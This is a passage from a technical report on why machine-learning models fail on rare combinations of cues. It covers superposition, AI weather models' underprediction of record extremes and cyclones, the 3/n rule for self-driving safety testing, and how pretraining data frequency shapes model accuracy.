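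The limit exists because shifted inputs look exactly like ordinary inputs from the other class. After the shift, an input labelled +1 usually has a reliable cue of +1 and weak cues centred on −η. The 5% of ordinary −1 inputs whose reliable cue is wrong have the same pattern. A classifier can't tell the two groups apart, so if it gets one right, it must get the other wrong.

### Why training doesn't settle on one cue here

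Gradient starvation and the other effects described earlier lead training towards a few cues, but this model uses thousands. One reason is that each weak cue removes only a little of the training error, which leaves plenty for the others to reduce. Another is that the weak cues are strong in combination. In a linear model trained from zero, a cue's squared strength determines its share, and the weak cues' squares add up to 10,000 × 0.03² = 9, compared with about 0.8 for the reliable cue. An L2 penalty also favours the weak cues more than an L1 penalty would.

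Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained linear classifiers on images of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to cues that were barely related to the label. A classifier trained on only the cues more strongly related to the label was more robust to small, deliberate changes in the image. Letting it use more cues raised its accuracy on unaltered images but made it less robust.

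This is strong evidence that more cues can make a model more fragile, but the shift comes from an attacker who knows the right answer and moves every cue against it. Accidental disturbances are usually unrelated to the label. If a new camera lowered all 10,000 cues by 0.06, the average would be wrong for nearly every +1 input and right for nearly every −1 input. Overall accuracy would fall to about 50%, a severe failure but not a complete reversal.

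### Storing more features than there is room for

So far, each cue has had its own place in the input, but cues may have to share space inside a neural network. Each layer represents an input as a list of numbers, and researchers often describe a feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 100 numbers can have at most 100 directions at right angles to one another.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, meaning that a feature's readout also picks up part of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

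In the simplest case, a network stores two features in one number. The first feature adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, so the network decodes a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second. This works when only one feature occurs. When both occur, they cancel to zero, and the output is the same as if neither had occurred.

Training can still favour this arrangement when features are rare. If each feature is independently active in 1% of inputs, both are active in only one input in 10,000. A network that stored only the first feature would miss the second in one input in 100.

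The same reasoning applies to larger networks. Elhage and colleagues split the training loss into separate terms for inputs with no active features, one active feature, two, and so on. If there are 20 independent features and each is active 1% of the time, the terms have very different weights:

| Active features | Share of inputs |
|---|---|
| None | 81.8% |
| One | 16.5% |
| Two | 1.6% |
| Three or more | 0.1% |

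Eight features are active together in about one input in 90 billion, so training does almost nothing to make the network handle that case.

Interference grows with the number of active features. If feature i is active with strength aᵢ and has a direction vᵢ of length 1, the readout of feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum covers all the other features, and vⱼ · vᵢ measures how much two directions overlap. Suppose every active feature has strength 1 and every overlap is 0.1 in size. If the overlaps have random signs, 4 other active features typically change the readout by about 0.2, and it takes 100 of them to change it by 1, which is as much as the feature itself contributes. If all the overlaps have the same sign, 10 other features are enough.

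### Correlated features get a different arrangement

How a network stores features depends partly on how often they occur together in training. Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks tended to store correlated features at right angles, where they don't interfere. If there wasn't enough room, the networks placed correlated features close together, so that each strengthened the other's readout. With even less room, they stored only the sum of two features. The network then reconstructs an input correctly if it has both features, but reconstructs an input with just one as half of each.

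These arrangements protect combinations of features that are common in training, so cancellation is more likely when an input combines features that rarely occur together. Superposition therefore doesn't mean that a model will fail on every case where many cues agree, and cues that often appear together may be among the best protected.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, examined this with the correlations found in real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage from a set of Wikipedia articles. They then trained a network to compress each list of words into a much smaller layer and reconstruct the list from that layer.

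The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" from that word alone, but interference from related words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages containing it. The network was using the surrounding words as evidence for "Beatles". It tended to do this when the compressed layer was very small or when training penalised large weights, because sharing directions between related words requires less total weight than storing each word separately.

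Related words help the network, but they can also cause errors, as Prieto and colleagues describe for "Christmas". Words such as "December" raise its readout even in passages that don't mention Christmas. To avoid false alarms, the network subtracts a constant from the readout and sets negative results to zero. The subtraction also weakens the readout when "Christmas" appears in an unusual context. With no other words present, the output was only about 0.2 instead of the correct 1.

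As a rough example, suppose the word "Christmas" adds 0.8 to its own readout, the related words in a typical December passage add 0.6 in total, and the network subtracts 0.6.

| Passage | Calculation | Output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Christmas" with the usual related words | 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| "Christmas" alone | 0.8 − 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| The usual related words alone | 0.6 − 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
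| Twice as many related words alone | 1.2 − 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The last row is a stacked case, in which the related words all point to a word that isn't there. The constant is large enough for the usual amount of agreement but not for twice as much. Related words don't always add up this way. Prieto and colleagues found that when all twelve months appeared in a passage, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancelled out, because some months raise its readout and others lower it.

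### Combinations that natural data never contains

An attacker can look for combinations of features that interfere with each other as much as possible. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied a small network that had to identify which of several classes had the most total evidence in its input. The network had fewer internal dimensions than classes, so the directions it used to represent different classes overlapped.

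The most effective attack changes evidence for many classes at once, including classes that seem unrelated to the mistake. It changes each piece in proportion to how far that evidence moves the network's internal state from the right class towards the wrong one. The individual changes can be too small to alter which class really has the most evidence, but their interference adds up and changes the network's answer. Natural inputs activate few features at once, which keeps the interference manageable.

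When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles to one another, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In this setting, superposition caused the errors. The researchers point out that other networks may be vulnerable for other reasons. The attacks also use constructed inputs, so they provide only indirect evidence about natural stacked cases, whose cues have often appeared together in training.

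Training on attacked inputs can reduce the interference by removing cues. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained small networks to reconstruct inputs with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Ordinary training kept all 100 features in two of the four settings tested, while training that included attacked inputs dropped exactly the 70 weak ones in all four settings. The data were artificial, and the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so the split may be less clean elsewhere. But a network that has dropped weak cues can no longer respond to them when the right answer depends on their total.

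## Deployed systems in weather, driving and medicine

Weather forecasting is a good place to look for these failures outside the laboratory. Some major forecasting centres already run neural networks alongside their older models, as Tandon reports in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (2026), and anyone can compare a forecast with the weather that followed.

Older, physics-based weather models start from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and solve equations of motion, heat and moisture to predict what comes next. The usual standard of comparison is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). In an AI weather model, a neural network replaces the equations. Developers train it on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with short forecasts to fill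 in a global grid. The network learns to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, often six, and the software feeds each prediction back in to forecast further ahead.

AI weather models have mostly beaten numerical models on overall scores. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, review 73 studies and note that Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat HRES, a numerical model, on 90% of 1,380 measures. GraphCast also did better on extreme heat and cold at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast applies). Those extremes were rare, but the training data contained others like them.

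### Records in heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared the physics-based model HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, on weather more extreme than the same place had seen in the training period. For each of the 244,450 quarter-degree grid squares covering all land outside Antarctica, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 for each calendar month between 1979 and 2017. They counted any value beyond these in the test years, 2018 and 2020, as a record.

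The main measure was root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error. Over all weather in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models had lower wind errors. But for record heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lowest errors at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in forecasts only a few days ahead.

| Type of record | Records in 2020 | Share of all places and times checked | Typical error of the AI models | Typical error of HRES |
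|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 162,751 | 0.09% | Too cool | Slightly too cool |
| Cold | 32,991 | 0.02% | Too warm | Little affected by the size of the record |
| Wind | 53,345 | 0.03% | Too weak | Slightly too weak |

The shares are the counts divided by the roughly 179 million combinations of place and time in the test year. At these shares, even if squared errors on heat records were ten times their usual size, the average squared error over all weather would rise by less than 1%.

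The AI models' errors also grew with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. In two-day forecasts, the growth was almost linear for all three kinds of record, and most of the error was bias in one direction. The models forecast too few records. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a soft cap, as if each place had a value that the forecasts tended not to exceed.

The comparison slightly favoured the AI models. Their starting data included observations from up to nine hours after the nominal start of the forecast, compared with three hours for HRES. The two kinds of forecast were also scored against different estimates of the true weather, but HRES still did better when Zhang and colleagues tested operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same estimate as HRES. The result also held in 2018. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring squares, so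 the number of records overstates the amount of evidence. When they kept only the largest record per square and month, HRES still did better at almost all lead times.

### Extrapolation, smoothing and a warming climate

Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to extrapolation, which means predicting beyond the range of the training data, where (as the theory of totals showed) many rules fit equally well. The records in their study are local, though. A temperature that breaks the March record in one square may be normal there in May, or normal in March a few hundred kilometres further south. The networks have therefore produced most of these temperatures before, but were not trained on them for that place and season. A cap at a local value would mean that the networks rely partly on place and season to limit the temperatures they predict.

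The version of GraphCast that made the 2020 forecasts was trained on data up to 2019, so its training set may have included precedents for some of the values that counted as records in 2020. It still forecast the 2020 records less accurately than HRES did.

Smoothing is another possible cause. The three AI models are deterministic, so each gives a single forecast rather than a range. Developers often train such models to minimise squared error, which makes the average of the possible outcomes the best forecast. If a storm might pass to either side of a city, that average is a wide area of moderate wind that neither outcome would bring. HRES simulates one possible outcome, so it keeps the sharp peak in wind speed.

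Averages seldom reach extreme values, so smoothing can explain why the AI models forecast too few records. It explains their larger errors much less well. Suppose the predictable part of the weather accounts for 90% of its variance. On days that turn out 4 standard deviations hotter than normal, the predictable part averages 3.6 standard deviations above normal, only 0.4 below the actual temperature.

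| Forecast | Average error | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part only (smooth) | −0.4 | 0.50 |
| Predictable part plus realistic random variation (sharp) | −0.4 | 0.59 |

The sharp forecast is too low by the same amount on average, because its random variation is unrelated to the variation that occurred. It is also more scattered, so its total error is larger. The AI models have a higher error on records than HRES, although smoothing would give them a lower one if they and HRES captured the predictable part equally well. This calculation assumes that HRES produces extremes about as often as they occur, which Zhang and colleagues found to be roughly true, apart from slightly too many heat records at short lead times.

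The same calculation shows that a bias that grows in a straight line with the size of the event is not necessarily a sign of a fault. Even the ideal forecast is 0.5 standard deviations too low on days 5 standard deviations hotter than normal. The steepness of the growth matters more. The ideal forecast's shortfall grows by 0.1 degrees for each extra degree of heat, whereas the shortfall of a forecast that never passed the old record would grow by a full degree for each degree above that record.

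Judging forecasts only on days chosen by what happened can also favor a model that exaggerates, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by choosing cases in which HRES and the operational GraphCast had both forecast a record. HRES was still more accurate, though there were far fewer such cases. They also raised and lowered all of a model's forecasts by a common multiple of their usual spread, then counted hits and false alarms. HRES still did better, although raising GraphCast's forecasts should have closed most of the gap if their only fault had been that they were uniformly muted.

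A warming climate explains some of the pattern, but not most of it. Heat records outnumbered cold ones by about five to one in 2020, and a network that had learned an older, cooler climate would underestimate temperatures during record heat. But it would also underestimate them during record cold, when these models' predictions were too high. Warming has no obvious connection with the wind errors either. It does make the weakness matter more, because heat records become more frequent.

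That leaves extrapolation as the most likely main cause, but the comparison can't prove it because HRES and the AI models differ in almost everything, including resolution and how they use observations. A stronger test would change the training data and keep the network the same.

### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran that test. A "gray swan" is an event physically possible but too rare to appear in the training data. They tested FourCastNet, an AI weather model that takes relatively little compute to train, on tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons). Meteorologists rank these storms from Category 1 to Category 5. The lower the air pressure at the centre, measured in hectopascals (hPa), the stronger the storm.

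Sun and colleagues removed every training snapshot in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This removed a quarter of the data and, roughly speaking, all cyclones of Category 3 and above. For comparison, they made another set by removing a random quarter of the data but keeping the strong cyclones. In two other sets, they removed strong cyclones from only one basin, the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained five copies of the network on each set, including the full one, and tested all 25 on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

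| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Storms intensify, but not quite enough |
| A random quarter removed | About the same |
| Strong cyclones removed everywhere | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed from one basin | Storms in that basin intensify, many to below 970 hPa, but less accurately than with the full data |

Hurricane Lee reached 960 hPa in ERA5 in 2023, but Sun and colleagues report that no forecast from the copies trained without strong cyclones went below 980 hPa. When these copies started from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in their training data, they forecast that it would weaken. Even a slight bias towards familiar values adds up when a model uses each forecast as the input for the next. If each six-hour step removed 3% of a storm's remaining excess strength, 46% would be gone after five days.

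Smoothing can't explain the difference between the copies, since they all had the same structure and loss function. The amount of data and a warming climate can't explain it either, because the copies that lost a random quarter of the data did well. The usual tests didn't reveal the problem, since the copies trained without strong cyclones were as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and cyclone tracks.

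The training data for the copies without strong cyclones still included many winter storms with very low pressure outside the tropics, but this did not help those copies forecast strong tropical cyclones. In the tropics, low pressure nearly always comes with very strong winds. Further from the equator, the link is much looser, and storms get their energy in a different way. So the network's response to low pressure depended on the surrounding conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest shortcut explanation, that a model relies on pressure alone.

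Strong cyclones in another basin did help, even though the inputs include location information. Similar storms elsewhere may also explain why GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024 well, an apparent success that Zhang and colleagues mention.

Gradient-wind balance, a physical rule that links wind and pressure in a cyclone, did not distinguish good forecasts from bad ones. Near the storm's centre, the copies of the model trained on the full data violated the rule about as badly as those trained without strong cyclones. Sun and colleagues conclude that missing examples are the main problem and that enforcing the rule might not fix it.

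The experiment removed strong storms from the training data entirely, though, while this report is mostly about cases that are present but rare. In the full data, about 5% of snapshots had a tropical pressure below 970 hPa, roughly the level of a Category 5 storm, and that was enough for fairly good forecasts. It is unknown how performance falls as that share drops from 5% to zero. Removing just the North Atlantic's strong storms suggests an answer for one basin, but they made up only about 9% of the snapshots removed in the global test, so the network still had most of the others to learn from.

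### Good tracks and weak winds

AI models have consistently forecast cyclone tracks well. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested newer probabilistic models, which produce a set of possible forecasts, called an ensemble. They scored each ensemble by how much probability it gave to the storm's true location. The best AI model, FGN, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. GenCast, an older AI model, beat the ECMWF ensemble on 78%.

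FGN and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. Chalumeau and colleagues took the highest wind from each ensemble member before averaging, so the averaging did not flatten the peaks. The weak winds are therefore further evidence that smoothing is not the whole explanation, at least for models trained to produce a realistic range of outcomes.

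But it also points to a cause unrelated to rarity. ERA5 itself underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, so a model that copied it perfectly would too. FGN and GenCast had additional training on ECMWF's sharper operational data, yet their winds remained closer to ERA5's. In an earlier set of storms, a version of GenCast trained on ERA5 forecast storms that were too weak at shorter lead times even compared with ERA5, so some of the error comes from the model itself.

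Sun and colleagues offer a reason for the contrast between track and strength forecasts. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and those winds are common, so a network can learn them from ordinary days and apply what it learned to an extraordinary storm. If so, the success with tracks should disappear when the path itself is unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) supports this. It covers storms from 2020 to 2024 and finds that Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

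The newer models also preserve the relationships between cues. Chalumeau and colleagues ranked storms by wind and by central pressure, then correlated the two rankings. The correlation was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. FGN learned this relationship even though its loss function scores each variable and each place separately. A model can evidently learn that low pressure and strong wind occur together and still underestimate how extreme both are.

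It is not yet clear how well the newer models predict the kind of records Zhang and colleagues studied. Probabilistic models avoid smoothing, but they learn from the same historical data. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues said they were still evaluating such models.

### Events with several drivers

Some weather is dangerous because it combines conditions, such as heat with humidity or cold with wind. *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2024) examined three events using GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet and HRES.

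In the Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021, the temperature reached 49.6°C, 4.6 degrees above Canada's previous record. At the grid points nearest Vancouver, Seattle and Portland, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were about as accurate as HRES. Over the whole region, HRES had smaller errors than the two AI models in forecasts up to six and a half days ahead, although the AI models had been better in an ordinary summer. This fits the pattern in the records study, but it is only one event.

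The humid heatwave in South Asia in April 2023 is closer to a stacked case, since high temperature and high humidity both raise the danger to health. Both AI models that Pasche and colleagues could use here underestimated the combined heat index over Bangladesh more than HRES did. Their humidity predictions were too low, especially Pangu-Weather's, and their temperature predictions were mostly too low as well. However, neither model predicts humidity at the surface, so Pasche and colleagues had to substitute humidity at a fixed pressure level near the ground. The two estimates of the true weather also disagreed considerably. The underestimate may therefore reflect a cue missing from the data rather than one that training suppressed.

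The third event, a winter storm that brought severe cold and wind to Texas in February 2021, had the opposite result. At College Station, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather forecast the wind chill substantially better than HRES, while FourCastNet was sometimes wrong by more than 40 degrees. The wind-chill formula that Pasche and colleagues used shows that combining temperature and wind errors contributed little beyond their separate effects. At −15°C with a wind of 40 km/h, the wind chill is about −27°C. A forecast that is 5 degrees too warm raises it by 6.7 degrees, and one that puts the wind at 30 km/h raises it by 1.4. Making both mistakes raises it by 7.9, slightly less than the sum. An accurate wind-chill forecast therefore depended mostly on temperature, which the AI models predicted better. Messori and colleagues cite another comparison for the same storm, in which Microsoft's Aurora matched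 an American physics-based model one day ahead but was less accurate by seven days ahead.

Atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that bring much of the heavy rain to western coasts, show more clearly what single-variable scores can miss. They form when moisture and wind occur together in a particular shape. Messori and colleagues report that AI models often match or beat HRES on moisture transport at individual grid points but identify rivers that are too small, too weak and too smooth. Along the US West Coast, HRES detected the rivers better than five AI models in the first four days of the forecast. Aurora had low errors on individual variables but was the worst at finding the rivers.

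### From a record to the cues behind it

None of these studies shows which cues an AI model used. Zhang and colleagues selected weather events by their record outcomes, so a separate argument is needed to show that many correlated cues agreed in those events.

The argument is reasonable for heat. Suppose four independent drivers, say warm air from the south, sunshine, dry soil and sinking air, contribute equally to the temperature. For the total to be 4 standard deviations above normal, the drivers must average 2 of their own standard deviations above normal. All four at 2 is much more likely than one at 8 and the rest at zero, so most such records would occur when several drivers are high together. But if one driver can occasionally take extreme values alone, records might come mainly from that driver. Which pattern holds could easily vary by place and season.

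Even if most records are stacked cases, the under-prediction in Zhang and colleagues' data has three possible explanations. The AI model might use every driver and add them up correctly within the familiar range, but level off beyond it. It might lack one of the drivers as an input. Or it might have neglected a driver that adds little on ordinary days because the others usually imply it. Gradient starvation predicts the third failure, but the under-prediction would look the same in all three cases.

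The models are too accurate overall to be ignoring most of the drivers of temperature. A model that used only one of the four independent drivers would explain a quarter of the variation and could not compete with HRES on ordinary days.

Researchers could test a weather model as Alavi tested the image classifier, by changing one driver at a time and then several together. They would start from the state of the atmosphere before a heatwave, replace the soil moisture or the wind pattern with ordinary values, and run both the AI model and a physics-based one. If the AI model responded correctly to each driver alone but too weakly to all of them together, the fault would lie in how it combines them. If it hardly responded to one driver, the fault would lie in how it handles that driver.

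### Driving and the 3/n rule

Weather services have decades of global data in which to look for extremes. Developers of self-driving cars have less to work with, because dangerous situations are a tiny fraction of ordinary driving and seldom repeat. Researchers call this the curse of rarity. It affects both training and testing, since almost every recorded mile contains no dangerous situation. If a dangerous situation comes up once in 100,000 miles, a million miles of driving contains about ten. Chance alone makes an estimate of their frequency uncertain by about a third, and the car's software has only those ten examples to learn how such situations vary.

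A clean test record proves less than it seems to. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting this to 5% gives pn = ln 20, or almost exactly 3. So after n trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about

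3/n

If a self-driving system covers a million miles without a fatal crash, its true rate could still be as high as three fatal crashes per million miles, at 95% confidence. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one per 100 million miles. To show with the same confidence that a system is no worse, a company would need 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year would need six years to drive that far, and one fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 470 million miles.

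The rule requires even more driving to test stacked cases, because they are rare. If a million miles contains ten of them and the car handles all ten, its failure rate on stacked cases could still be as high as 26%. (The exact formula gives slightly less than 3/n when n is small.) Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 such cases, or 30 million miles. These figures also assume independent trials of the same system. A thousand trips down one street in dry weather provide far less evidence than a thousand independent trials, and a software update that changes how the car detects its surroundings casts doubt on much of the earlier evidence.

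### Looking up the rare patients

Unlike a car company, a hospital can look up its rare cases. At the hospital from the start of this report, one patient in a thousand has all eight warning signs, and the true risk for these patients is 95%. The hospital's last 50,000 records should include about 50 of them. A model that gives each a 9% risk would predict four or five emergencies, but the records would show 47 or 48. Anyone who sorts the records by number of warning signs could see the error without a statistical test.

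Detecting smaller errors requires more patients. The additive model that slightly underestimated every sign gave these patients a risk of 87%, which implies 43 or 44 emergencies among the 50. The difference from the true count is about 1.7 times the variation expected by chance, so it only suggests an error. With 200 such patients, from 200,000 records, the difference would be about 3.4 times that variation, which is much stronger evidence.

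## Large pretrained models and whether more data supplies the rare combinations

Most networks in the controlled experiments learned their task from a few thousand examples. Many current systems instead begin with pretraining, in which a large network learns from general text or images, often from the web, before being applied to a particular task. That data might contain enough rare cases to correct errors that remain after training on small datasets.

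### How many rare cases a web-sized dataset contains

The table applies rates from earlier examples to three dataset sizes. UrbanCars has 8,000 training images, and LAION-400M, an open dataset, has 400 million captioned images from the web. The last column is for 100 billion images.

| Type of case | Share of cases | In 8,000 | In 400 million | In 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cues with a common cause, all present | 0.16% | 13 | 640,000 | 160 million |
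| Two independent shortcuts (each wrong 5% of the time), both misleading | 0.25% | 20 | 1 million | 250 million |
| Four such shortcuts, all misleading | 0.0006% | 0.05 | 2,500 | 625,000 |
| Eight such shortcuts, all misleading | 4 in 100 billion | 0 | 0.02 | 4 |

Only a small part of a web dataset is relevant to any one task. If one image in 10,000 is relevant, the counts in the last column fall to 16,000, 25,000, about 60 and zero. A very large dataset can therefore contain plenty of cases where many cues agree because they share a cause, but hardly any where many independent shortcuts all mislead. Pretraining may also make complex cues easier to learn, in the compression sense described earlier, because a network that already detects animal shapes needs little new information to use them.

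The best evidence that more data helps comes from Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They trained models at Google DeepMind to match images with text, using datasets of 1, 10 and 100 billion examples. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, so a model trained on the 10-billion set went through it ten times. The comparison therefore separates the effect of new examples from that of more computation.

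Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion different examples made no significant difference on standard benchmarks, but it helped more with rarer material. A mid-sized model's accuracy at identifying where in the world a household item was photographed rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. Retrieval also improved more for languages with little text on the web, such as Telugu (0.036% of the data), than for common languages.

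Training on the larger dataset did not weaken the models' associations between gender and occupation, such as their tendency to match women's faces with "secretary" rather than "manager". The smaller datasets are random samples of the largest one, so all three contain the same correlations in the same proportions. This is only indirect evidence about shortcuts, because a photograph of a face contains no reliable cue to a person's job that the models could have used instead. The study included no images in which a reliable cue is visible and several shortcuts point to the wrong answer.

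The gap in accuracy between households of different incomes is more similar to worst-group accuracy. When the data grew tenfold, this gap fell only from 33.0 to 32.1 points for the largest model and rose slightly for the mid-sized one.

### Counting what the training data contains

Researchers had to count how often particular things occur in training data before they could say whether more of it would help with rare cases. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues did this for facts in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). For a question such as where the poet Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

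Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by measuring how well people answered the questions with the relevant text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also removed the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model from scratch. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many documents, which is good evidence that the documents themselves matter.

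Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning either name alone no longer predicted accuracy. This suggests that the combination matters. A model could be trained on many documents about Dante and many about Florence without learning the fact that connects them.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, extended the counting to images. They tested 34 models on 4,029 concepts, such as animals and household objects, and found that performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of a concept's frequency:

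accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of training examples)

Suppose b is 10 percentage points, about the slope of BLOOM's results. Going from 100 to 1,000 examples then adds 10 points, and so does going from 1 million to 10 million. The first step takes 900 more examples, and the second takes 9 million.

If the same line holds as a whole dataset grows, a tenfold increase in data adds b points to accuracy on every concept, common or rare. A concept that is 1,000 times rarer than another therefore stays 3b points behind until accuracy on the common concept nears its ceiling. This would fit the results at 100 billion examples, where performance had stopped improving on standard benchmarks but not on rarer material. But this is an extrapolation, because Udandarao and colleagues compared concepts within datasets.

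They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Among the higher-capacity models, each extra point on ImageNet was associated with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as models improved.

The scores in both studies are now out of date. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need a quadrillion parameters to answer rare questions well, and elsewhere in the paper put the figure at a quintillion. They extrapolated from a line fitted to one family of models with fixed training data, so neither figure is a forecast for later models trained on other data. The relationship between performance and frequency has held up better, and researchers have since mostly studied whether it extends from single items to combinations.

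### A rare pair or two rare words

A pair of things can be rare because one of them is rare, or because two common things seldom occur together. Counting how often the pair occurs doesn't separate these possibilities. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares a pair's actual frequency with the frequency expected if the two words were independent:

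PMI = ln( p(a and b) / (p(a) · p(b)) )

Here is how it works for two invented pairs in a collection of 400 million captions.

| | Captions with each word | Expected with both | Actual with both | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two common words | 4 million | 40,000 | 400 | −4.6 |
| Two rare words | 40,000 | 4 | 400 | +4.6 |

The pair of common words and the pair of rare words each occur 400 times, but the common words appear together a hundred times less often than they would by chance, and the rare words a hundred times more often.

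Qu and Xie tested versions of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a short caption for each possible class ("a photo of a broom") and picks the closest. They chose 200,000 word pairs, each an ImageNet class and another object, and had an image generator draw a scene for each pair. CLIP then had to name the ImageNet class. Its accuracy was 14 percentage points lower on the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than on the 5% with the highest.

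The reported correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. This must be calculated from averages over many images. Each individual answer is either right or wrong, so a 14-point difference in accuracy could produce only a weak correlation across individual images.

Image generators also learn from web data, so they might draw unusual pairs badly. Qu and Xie mostly avoided this problem in a second experiment by pasting a small picture of another object into real ImageNet photographs. The pasted picture covered at most a tenth of the image. The main object stayed the same, but accuracy was 10 points lower when the pasted object seldom occurred with the main object in the training captions.

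Larger models hardly helped. Across four versions of CLIP trained on the same 400 million images, the gap on the generated scenes shrank from 14.8 points in the smallest model to 13.4 in the largest. Because the training data stayed fixed, this comparison doesn't show whether more data would help.

These experiments are relevant to misdirection but help little with under-response. CLIP did best on combinations with high PMI, which include cases where many cues agree with the right answer. In the earlier example of ten cues with a common cause, any two cues occur together about three times as often as chance predicts, a PMI of about +1.1. For all ten together, Qu and Xie's version of the formula for more than two items gives about +16.6. Combinations with low PMI resemble the cow on the beach, where sand and sea go together but neither goes with a cow.

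### New combinations that cause little trouble

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* reached a much more optimistic conclusion. In it, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for test images and captions whose objects had each appeared in a model's training data, but never all together. They then measured retrieval, in which the model has to find the image that belongs to a caption, or the caption that belongs to an image.

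CLIP did about as well on new combinations of objects as on familiar ones when searching for images, but slightly worse on the new ones when searching for captions. The geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies predicted success. For two objects seen 1 million times and 100 times, the geometric mean is 10,000, far below the ordinary average of about 500,000, so the rarest object matters most.

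The two groups tested some of the same models, including a version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, so the disagreement must come largely from the tests. In retrieval, every object named in the caption helps to identify the right image. If the caption is "a dog on a surfboard", both objects count towards the correct photograph, even if the model has never seen them together. In Qu and Xie's task, the label is only "dog", so the surfboard doesn't help and may favour another class, such as "seashore". Retrieval is also a lenient test, because a search counts as successful if the right item is among the first ten results.

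"New" also means different things in the two studies. Two words that each occur in 10,000 of 400 million captions would appear together by chance in about 0.25 captions on average, so a count of zero is unsurprising and doesn't show whether they clash. If an image contains five objects, the training data may include every pair of them but not all five together.

When the task was to find captions, 89–98% of the test images contained a set of objects that never all appeared together in the training data. Wiedemer and colleagues counted an object only if it appeared in both the image and its caption, and captions often leave out the background, so these figures overstate how new the images were. Even so, a model can evidently cope with a combination that is missing from its web training data.

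Whether a combination needs its own training examples may depend on how its parts combine. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) observes that "black" means much the same in "black shoes" and "black horse", so a model can handle a new pairing by combining what it knows about each word. "Before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so learning one may not help with the other. Colours are also mentioned more often. "Black" occurs in 3.2% of the captions in a LAION dataset, while only 0.2%, according to the paper, contain material for learning about time. In 400 million captions, 0.2% would still be 800,000 examples, so rarity is probably not the whole difficulty.

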